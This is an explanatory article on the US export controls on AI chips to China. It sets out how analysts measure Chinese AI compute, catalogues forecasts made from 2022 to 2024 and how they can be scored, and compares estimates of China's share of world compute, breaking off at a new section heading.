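# How forecasts of Chinese AI compute after the 2022 export controls have fared

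## What did the export controls restrict, and how is a country's AI compute measured?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Many analysts predicted that China would fall far behind in the computing power used to train AI, or "compute". Others predicted that the controls would fail because Chinese companies would buy legal substitutes, smuggle chips or make their own. There are now four years of evidence on these predictions, but the rules changed several times in that period, and forecasters used "compute" to mean quite different quantities.

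### AI chips and the links between them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a model consists mostly of repeating one basic calculation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most AI chips descend from graphics cards, which is why people still call them GPUs (graphics processing units). The American company Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else. Its A100 shipped in 2020 and its much faster H100 in late 2022.

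Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A large model needs far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a useful time, and its parameters do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Each chip calculates corrections from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine those corrections before any can continue. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data, so slow links between chips or slow memory beside each processor can leave even a fast chip idle.

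### The October 2022 rule and the chips that fitted under it

The rule text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two tests together:

- Links: the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions.
- Arithmetic: its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.

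A chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters needed a licence for anything above both thresholds, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The stated aim was to limit China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and its surveillance of citizens. A forecast about Chinese commercial models is therefore not, strictly speaking, a forecast of whether the rule achieved that aim.

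The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment and American help for advanced chip factories in China. For processors, the threshold was the 14/16-nanometre process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower number means denser transistors. A ban on chip sales can cut off deliveries within weeks, while an equipment ban limits what Chinese factories can produce years later.

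Because the rule covered only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips without reducing their computing speed, and it did so within weeks. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that the new A800 moved data between chips at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. Nvidia told Lee that buyers could not program the A800 to go faster. This mattered legally because the rule also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s. An analyst Lee quoted still called the change a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

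Nvidia adapted the H100 into the H800 in the same way. By March 2023 the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The best source for its specifications is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s. The paper gives a link speed of 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Some sources give 300 GB/s for the H800, including *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI training.

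### The October 2023 rule

A year later BIS dropped the link test. Its reason, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was that some chips outside the first rule offered nearly the same ability to train AI models as the chips inside it. The new rule looks at arithmetic alone. It gives the old product of speed and bit length a name, total processing performance (TPP), and controls a data-centre chip in either of two cases:

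- its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more.

The second case stops designers from evading the rule by cutting a forbidden chip into two halves, each with a TPP of 2,400, and selling customers twice as many. Each half would pass the first test, but its density would be the same as that of the whole chip. At a TPP of 1,600, any chip smaller than about 270 square millimetres is controlled. A second, lower tier covers certain less dense chips, which exporters could ship to China after notifying BIS. The 1,600 threshold applies only together with the density test, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. The density condition left room for a large chip with a modest TPP, and Nvidia soon built one.

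The rule named no products, but Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the chips it covered in a filing on the day of the announcement. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied the limits to the company immediately (Fortune, 2023). By then, the A800 and H800 had been legal to export for about a year.

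BIS also widened the licence requirement to many other countries, and to companies there with a Chinese parent, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The wider requirement did not stop Chinese firms from renting chips in foreign data centres. BIS wrote that it was concerned about this and asked for comments.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. It suits inference (running a finished model for users) better than training. The table compares the three export chips. The dates come from the chip sales dataset of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The last column is derived from figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count the country's chips.

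| Chip | Based on | What Nvidia reduced | Legal sale to China | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | October 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 |
| H800 | H100 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 1 |
| H20 | H100 generation | Arithmetic, by about 85% | February 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 |

The sale dates in the H20's row end with the first ban on it. Policy has since moved in both directions:

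- December 2024: BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, from the HBM2E generation upward.
- April 2025: the US government stopped sales of the H20.
- July 2025: Nvidia said that the government had promised to license H20 sales again.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% cut for the government.
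- August 2026: China admitted its first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- November 2026: Nvidia said that it would stop selling the H200 in China, a day after new US export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

US permission to sell chips to China is a poor guide to how many arrive. In July 2026, about seven months after Trump's announcement, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Policy changes like these also mean that forecasts of Chinese compute that assumed a fixed policy relied on an assumption that proved false.

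### Four things that "compute" can mean

A forecast that China will have a tenth of America's AI compute could refer to the stock, which is all the compute a country holds at a given date, or the flow, which is what it adds in a year. The two can differ a good deal. If a country adds 1 unit of compute in the first year, 3 in the second and 9 in the third, the third year's flow makes up 9 of the 13 units in its stock. A ban that halts the flow leaves the existing stock running, so the country's share of the world stock at first falls less than its share of the flow. But when purchases elsewhere grow this fast, its share of the stock soon falls too.

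A third quantity is the largest single training run, meaning the most computation any developer in the country has used to train one model. It depends on how many chips one company can gather and link, and how long it can spare them from other work. At any moment, most chips may be serving users or running experiments. A country whose chips are concentrated in a few companies may manage a larger run than a country with more chips spread across many companies.

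Model capability depends on training compute, but also on data, the training method and the developers' skill. A forecaster can therefore be right that China's compute will fall behind but wrong that its models will too. Analysts often express capability as a capability lag, the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Capability is the easiest of the four to check because outsiders can test a released model themselves, while the other three are nearly always estimates.

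### How much arithmetic goes into one model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training one model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows from four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the maker claims for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice, given the time they spend waiting for data. For example, 10,000 H100s might run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying the number of chips, peak speed, utilisation and time gives about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

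The two export rules affected different factors in the formula. Once Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rule, its remaining effect was to lower utilisation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 handled communication during training, leaving fewer for the model's own arithmetic. The 2023 rule cut peak speed, and smuggling raises the number of chips. Time is the only factor that no export rule restricts. A developer with half the chips can reach the same total by training for twice as long, but only up to a point, because rivals make progress in the meantime.

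### H100-equivalents

Chips such as the H20 and H100 differ greatly in speed, so analysts don't simply add up the number of chips in a country. They convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed on paper. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI's method, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

Converting chip counts to H100e greatly changes how purchases of different chips compare. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s during the year they could be legally sold, but the A800s amount to 38,000 H100e and the H800s to 116,000. China later bought about 1.5 million H20s, roughly thirteen times the number of H800s, but they amount to about 224,000 H100e, less than twice the H800 total.

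A serious weakness of the unit is that it measures only arithmetic. It overstates the H800, which counts as a full H100 even though its links are slower, and link speed was the one thing the 2022 rule took away. It understates the H20, which counts for less than a sixth of an H100, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving a model to users because of its memory. The unit also leaves out software. This matters most for Ascend, the chip line of the Chinese company Huawei and the main domestic alternative to Nvidia, because outsiders have had little chance to check how much of the claimed speed users get. A total in H100e is best read as a rough measure of training capacity on paper.

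### Who does the counting

No public register records how many AI chips China has, and sellers rarely disclose exact sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip types, with the help of the company's comments to investors, and then dividing each type's revenue by an estimated price. For the H20 in 2024, Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates of just over $12 billion in revenue and about a million chips, or about $12,000 each. At prices between $10,000 and $15,000, the same revenue would imply between 0.8 and 1.2 million chips.

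Figures from Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on this method. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is decent agreement, but Huang's figures left out China. Epoch AI has no comparable accounts for Huawei and instead combines outside analysts' volume estimates.

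Other parts of China's compute are even harder to track. Smugglers hide their shipments. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, and when ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, none would say. Two estimates can differ widely just because one defines China's compute to include rented chips and the other doesn't.

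How uncertain an estimate is depends on where the chips came from. ChinaTalk gives a 90% confidence interval for each source of supply, which is a range judged 90% likely to contain the true number. The top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom for legal purchases, 2 times for Chinese-made chips, 3 times for rented chips, and about 7 times for smuggled chips.

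## What was predicted, and which predictions can be scored?

Analysts, officials, company executives and forum commenters made many public statements about the controls between September 2022 and June 2024, but few gave both a number and a date. Some of the best-known statements describe what the US government was trying to achieve, so they are not predictions.

### What the US government wanted

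Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was stating an aim, and he gave no size or date for the lead. Nobody can measure whether a lead is as large as it could have been, so this aim is harder to check than the older one, which could be checked by counting chip generations.

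In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published four days after the rule, Gregory Allen described four "chokeholds" that cut off China's access to AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines. Allen, who had earlier worked on AI strategy at the US Defense Department, wrote that the US government was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Readers often treat the paper as a forecast that Chinese AI would collapse.

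Allen wrote that the administration was "trying" to strangle the Chinese AI industry, and that its measures were "designed" to put about 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations out of business. Both statements are about what officials in Washington intended, so they could be true even if all 28 organisations prospered. Only evidence about those intentions could refute them, not a count of China's chips.

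Allen's paper also contains a few real predictions, some of them about Chinese chip factories. Its general prediction is that China's chips would fall further behind the rest of the world's, because the US government meant to keep its performance threshold fixed while chips elsewhere improved. For example, if the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a limit that matched them in 2022 would leave China with chips half as fast as the best in 2024 and a quarter as fast in 2026.

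Allen's prediction depends on the threshold staying fixed. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, confirmed that plan on 27 October 2022, according to a post quoted in *Analysis US restricts GPU sales to China*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. BIS replaced the threshold a year later. If the gap failed to grow, that change would not explain why, because the new rule was stricter. The permission to sell the H200 from December 2025 is a better explanation, because it loosened the limit.

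Allen (2022) went further in a November 2022 Time magazine article, *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*. He argued that US technology was irreplaceable in the near and medium term, so the immediate consequences were "essentially guaranteed to be disastrous for China". He left the long term open, because US allies might help China to develop replacements. By April 2023 he was more cautious about the short term too. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Allen (2023) wrote that the controls should hamper Chinese AI "in theory", but that Chinese evasion was "significant and growing". Of these three texts, the Time article comes closest to a plain forecast about China's near future, but Allen did not quantify "disastrous".

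### Predictions of a wide gap

In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gave different forecasts for different periods, which most commentators did not. Over one to three years, he expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, as Chinese stockpiles ran down. Over four to ten years, he still expected deep effects, but thought China would probably begin to find other sources of chipmaking equipment. The equipment might come less from Chinese inventors than from foreign manufacturers that removed the American parts from their machines to escape US rules. He called the effects over the coming decade "deeply uncertain".

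Sheehan's one-to-three-year period ended in October 2025. His four-to-ten-year period began only in October 2026, so his claim about equipment cannot fail before 2032.

Others made flatter claims. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, wrote that the October 2022 rules would "prevent" China from buying or making high-performance computing chips. Read literally, this claim is false if China bought or made even one such chip. If it meant that China would get few of them, the reader has to decide how many count as few. Analysts interviewed for *U.S. Chip Sanctions "Put Temporary Checkmate on China"* (Patterson, 2022) thought the rules would set Chinese chipmakers back by generations. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, poppinfresh (2022) could not tell whether the rules would slow Chinese AI by years or decades.

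Early claims about training compute are rare. One LessWrong commenter wrote in October 2022 that Chinese research would "stagnate at present Chinchilla-level runs". Google's DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model it described earlier that year, on 1.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The commenter gave no end date, but a clearly larger Chinese run would show the prediction to be wrong. A month later the same commenter described a slower harm, in which Chinese laboratories could keep their existing clusters and add grey-market chips, but would pay several times more for computing and hit a ceiling on model size.

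Another commenter in *Analysis US restricts GPU sales to China* gave China less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading chip factory within ten years and less than a 5% chance within twenty, whatever it chose to do. The commenter called these numbers off the cuff, but Allen and Sheehan gave no probabilities.

After the second rule, Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the United States as "wagering that time and innovation are on its side". That wager implies a forecast, but Rhodium, an outside research firm, inferred it from the rules, so a bad score would not show that any particular official had made it.

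### Predictions that the controls would fail or backfire

Critics were already arguing in September 2022 that a ban on Nvidia's chips would build up its Chinese rivals. Allen's paper sets out their reasoning. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and without customers they could not improve their own. A ban would give them those customers, so although it would hurt Chinese data centres at first, it would strengthen Chinese chip design in the long run.

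Allen accepted this logic but thought the October rule had dealt with it, because a designer with new customers still needs a factory. The rule barred foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, and Chinese factories from buying the American machines needed to make them. The dispute is about whether Chinese factories could produce good AI chips in quantity with the equipment they had or could still get.

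Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a blunter version in May 2023. If China could not buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", he told the Financial Times, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says*. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in the argument. He gave no quantity or date, so there is no point at which the prediction can be judged to have failed. Three years later he was still making it, and said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

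Growth at Huawei would not be enough to prove Huang right. CSIS's *Export Controls* answered "yes, certainly" to whether the rule would speed up China's development of its own technology, but added that the rule had not caused China's decision to pursue it. A proper test of the argument would require knowing how many chips Huawei would have made if Nvidia had kept selling freely.

The most checkable forecasts on this side came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In September 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, announced in their subtitle that US sanctions had failed. That is a judgement about the present, but the article also makes dated predictions:

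- By the end of 2024, China would have more than 1 million Nvidia chips at least as good as the A100.
- During 2024, several Chinese companies would be capable of training a model better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
- Within two years, Chinese designers would be able to deliver chips in the A100's class, in significant volumes, from the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.
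- In 2025 or 2026, Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5-nanometre chip, with large AI chips not long after, if the restrictions stayed as they were.

Much of their case was that the 2022 rule's test of link speed was weak. They argued that the slower links in the A800 and H800 did little harm to the usual ways of splitting a training run across chips. Even in the largest H100 systems, each chip exchanged only 50 GB/s with chips outside its server. They also pointed out that a manufacturer could legally sell China a chip ten times as fast as the H100 if its links ran at, say, 500 GB/s.

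This is a serious objection to Allen's prediction of a growing gap, because a fixed threshold alone would not have kept China at 2022 speeds.

Five weeks after the article appeared, BIS dropped the link test and, in the same package, tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, so the condition on the 5-nanometre forecast failed almost at once. A strict scorer would void that forecast, while a more lenient one would keep it, arguing that tighter rules made it harder to fulfil.

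In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China could compete using 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as the A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000, while an H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. By those figures, the H100 offered roughly two to two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the Huawei chip, though he put the gap at two to three times.

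He did not think higher manufacturing costs would stop China. By his figures, chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre, but most of an Nvidia chip's price is profit, and less than 20% is manufacturing, including memory and packaging. In a data centre that costs 100, chips might cost 55, of which manufacturing is 11. Tripling the manufacturing cost would raise the total only to 122 if nothing else changed.

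This calculation covers price, however, and barely addresses supply. If Chinese factories can make only a certain number of chips a year, extra money will not buy more of them. Aschenbrenner called the number China could make "a critical open question", but saw "at least a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years. He also thought it "quite plausible" that China would outbuild the United States on the largest training clusters, because electricity would be the main constraint and China adds generating capacity much faster. These forecasts assumed that the Chinese leadership would come to see advanced AI as a priority. He expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead on algorithms unless China stole their methods.

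The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. The critics Allen answered agreed that Chinese data centres would suffer at first, and Allen and Sheehan both accepted that China might recover later. Much of the disagreement was about which kind of compute mattered and over what period.

### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

Four things make a claim fit for scoring:

- a quantity, such as the stock of chips or the size of the largest training run;
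- a date by which it should reach a stated level;
- the condition on which it depends, if there is one;
- a way to resolve it, meaning an agreed source and agreed rules on what counts.

The SemiAnalysis forecast of 1 million "A100 caliber" chips has a quantity and a date, but it is hard to score because "A100 caliber" is ambiguous. Whether the forecast succeeded depends heavily on whether the term covers the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024, each with about half the A100's arithmetic speed. The forecast is also imprecise about total compute, since a million H800s are worth about three times as many H100e as a million A100s.

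The GPT-4 forecast has a similar problem. Patel and colleagues wrote that companies would be "capable" of training a better model. A company with enough chips might fulfill that forecast without training anything, but outsiders can only test released models.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, follows a better procedure. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the next year's edition grades it. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The authors grade themselves, which is a weakness, but they publish a reason for every verdict. They also concede that a forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

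Their misses were mostly errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export policy. Deadlines matter just as much for forecasts of Chinese compute, because a forecaster who sets no deadline can always say the event will happen later.

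### Scoring probabilities, intervals and single numbers

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who says an event is 80% likely scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

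If a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen, the average score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. A forecaster who called all five certain would average 0.2, because the forecast that failed would score 1. The LessWrong commenter's figure for a world-leading factory, taken as 1%, will score 0.0001 if China has no such factory in 2032 and 0.98 if it has one.

The score on one forecast is weak evidence of skill, since forecasts made at 80% confidence should fail one time in five. Scoring more forecasts helps, but less than it would if they were independent, because forecasts about Chinese compute tend to succeed or fail together. If Washington lets Nvidia sell a new chip to China, that affects the outcomes of predictions about stock, flow and training runs all at once.

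An interval forecast is correct if it contains the outcome, and about nine in ten of a forecaster's 90% intervals should. The interval also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A forecast of between 1,000 and 10 million chips will almost certainly be right, but it is useless. The outcome usually has an interval of its own, because nobody knows exactly how many chips China has. A forecast of 100,000 to 300,000 chips succeeded if the best later estimate is 150,000 to 250,000, and failed if that estimate is 400,000 to 600,000. If the later estimate is 250,000 to 500,000, the two ranges overlap only partly, and the forecast should be scored as unresolved.

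The simplest way to score a forecast of a single number is to divide the outcome by it. If the forecast was 200,000 chips, an outcome of 400,000 gives 2 and an outcome of 100,000 gives 0.5. Either way, the forecast was off by a factor of two. A ratio works better than a difference because compute has grown so fast that an error of 100,000 chips would be large in one year and minor a few years later. A ratio also converts easily into time. If a quantity doubles every year, a ratio of 0.5 means the forecast was one year early.

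The ratio's precision depends on the source of the chips. If the forecast was 200,000, a range as narrow as ChinaTalk's for legal purchases might put the outcome between 300,000 and 420,000. The ratio would then be between 1.5 and 2.1, so the forecast was clearly too low. A range as wide as the one for smuggled chips might run from 100,000 to 700,000, which gives a ratio between 0.5 and 3.5. In that case, the forecast could have been too high, too low or exactly right.

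### Why vague claims survive any outcome

CTV News' *U.S. curbs on microchips could throttle China's ambitions* reported analysts' view that Xi Jinping's technological ambitions "could be severely undermined" by the controls. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, a 2023 study of Chinese chipmakers, said the controls "could severely curb" China's progress in advanced chips "if rigorously enforced". That forecast looks right if Chinese production stalls, but growth would not prove it wrong, since enforcement may not have been rigorous and "could" never meant "will". Such caution may honestly reflect what an expert knows, but it leaves no way to tell from later events whether the expert's judgement was any good.

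Claims that the controls would "set back" or "slow" China have a different weakness. They compare China's actual progress with the progress it would have made without controls, which nobody can observe. If Chinese models trail American ones in 2026, they might have trailed by as much without the controls.

The same difficulty affects judgements of the policy itself. In CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf suggested two standards. The controls should be effective, meaning they keep restricted goods out of China, and not counterproductive, meaning they do not help American companies' foreign competitors. Analysts can roughly test effectiveness by counting chips. To test whether the controls helped Huawei, they also have to estimate how Huawei would have done without them.

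### Famous forecasts are not a random sample

People are more likely to remember a forecast with a striking title (such as "US Sanctions Have Failed"), a well-known author or a spectacular result than a careful paragraph about equipment parts. Forecasts in Chinese, and those that banks and consultancies sell to clients, are mostly missing from the public debate in English. A success rate for the claims collected here would therefore not measure how well experts in general foresaw events. Forecasting tournaments avoid part of the problem, because the organisers write the questions in advance and keep every answer. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, ran one with questions about Chinese chips.

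The individual claims are still worth checking against the quantity that each one concerns.

| Source and date | Claim | Quantity | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS (Allen), October 2022 | The gap in chip performance grows while the US threshold stays fixed | Speed of the best chips China can get, relative to the best elsewhere | No date |
| *Analysis US restricts GPU sales to China*, October 2022 | Chinese research stagnates at the level of Chinchilla | Largest training run | No date |
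| Sheehan, October 2022 | "Truly devastating" effect on access to advanced chips and on making them | Flow of imported and Chinese-made chips | October 2023 to October 2025 |
| Sheehan, October 2022 | China probably begins to find other sources of chipmaking equipment | Supply of equipment | October 2026 to October 2032 |
| Allen, November 2022 | Immediate consequences "disastrous for China" | None stated; flow of chips is the closest | Near term |
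| *Analysis US restricts GPU sales to China*, November 2022 | Under 1% chance of a world-leading Chinese chip factory in ten years, under 5% in twenty | Chinese manufacturing technology | 2032 and 2042 |
| DIGITIMES, December 2022 | China cannot buy or make high-performance computing chips | Flow of imported and Chinese-made chips | No date |
| Huang, in the Washington Examiner, May 2023 | China builds its own chips if it cannot buy American ones | Chinese chip output | No date |
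| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | More than 1 million Nvidia chips of A100 class or better in China | Stock | End of 2024 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | Several Chinese companies capable of training a model better than GPT-4 | Model capability, or the compute to reach it | End of 2024 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | A100-class chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process in significant volumes | Chinese chip output | September 2025 |
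| Patel and colleagues, September 2023 | A true 5-nanometre chip from Huawei and SMIC, if restrictions do not change | Chinese manufacturing technology | 2025 or 2026 |
| Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner), June 2024 | "Very reasonable chance" of 7-nanometre chips at large scale | Chinese chip output | "A few years" |
| Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner), June 2024 | "Quite plausible" that China outbuilds the US on the largest clusters, if its leaders make advanced AI a priority | Size of the largest training clusters | No date |

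## Did China fall behind in total computing power?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned nearly five times as much, about 5 million H100 equivalents out of a world stock of roughly 20 million. These figures appear to support the central prediction that China's stock would fall far behind, but the 5% leaves out several kinds of chips, and the low share does not show that the export controls caused the gap.

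### What the 5% counts

Epoch AI estimates sales of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips since 2022, then divides the chips among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. China's share is easier to identify than most owners' because some chips are sold almost entirely to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI assigns to China nearly all sales of the H800, the H20 and AMD's export chip, the MI308X, and assumes that Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly in China. It runs the model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and uses the median result as its headline figure.

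The count assigns each chip to its owner, regardless of where it is or who uses it, so a chip that a Chinese company rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's. The count also relies on the speeds Huawei claims for its Ascend chips. This matters because, by those figures, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of compute in China. If Ascend chips deliver less than Huawei claims, even 5% is too high.

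Smuggled chips are the largest omission from the count of compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and press investigations, estimates them at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world stock. Including them raises China's share from just over 5% to roughly 8%. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's revenue already includes those chips. The 90% confidence interval for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put China's share between about 7% and 13%.

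A later claim fits the upper half of that interval better. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100e, and more if many of the chips are newer models. But the article is from December 2026, so some of those chips may have arrived after the period Epoch AI covers.

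### Counting supply, demand and customs records

ChinaTalk estimated the same stock in two ways. The first adds up every source of supply and reaches 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of that total, about 1.03 million, is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The remaining 1.8 million or so, about 9% of the world stock, consists of 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers, 463,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling.

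ChinaTalk's estimate agrees well with the corrected Epoch AI figure but only weakly confirms it, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and for Huawei from Epoch AI. It adds about 204,000 H100e from Chinese makers that Epoch AI leaves out, such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon. Including those and the smuggled chips brings Epoch AI's figures to about 2 million H100e, close to 10% of the world stock.

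ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from the work that China's chips do:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
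4. The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is a floor, meaning the fewest chips that could do all the work.
5. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, the whole stock is 558,000 / 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The match with the supply count is less convincing than it looks, because the last step multiplies the floor by five, based on a 20% figure that nobody has measured. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the floor already allows for chips that stand idle overnight or between training runs, and the 20% allows for them again. If 20% of chips are working at a given moment, the calculation should divide the average number at work over the year, about 271,000, by 20%, which gives only 1.4 million.

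The two methods also err in different ways. A supply count includes chips that have burned out or are still in boxes, and it can miss unrecorded chips. A demand estimate misses any use its author did not think of, and it does not show whether the work runs on chips in China or on rented ones abroad.

According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply count, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. The commenter didn't specify the numerical precision, but if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

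Customs records provide the best check on all these numbers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 count based on them, which found that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the count. The records show where chips go rather than who owns them, and they run into 2026, so the 10% is not strictly comparable with the figures for the end of 2025. But it depends much less on guesses about Nvidia's customers.

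| Estimate | What it includes | China's compute (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | Legal imports and Huawei chips | A little over 1 million | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, owners plus smuggling | The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.7 million | Roughly 8% |
| ChinaTalk, supply, without rented chips | Legal imports, all Chinese makers, smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
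| ChinaTalk, supply | The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Chips needed for China's AI work | 558,000 (floor) to 2.8 million (central) | 3% to 14% |
| Epoch AI, customs | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | Not stated | About 10% |

### How the share has changed since 2022

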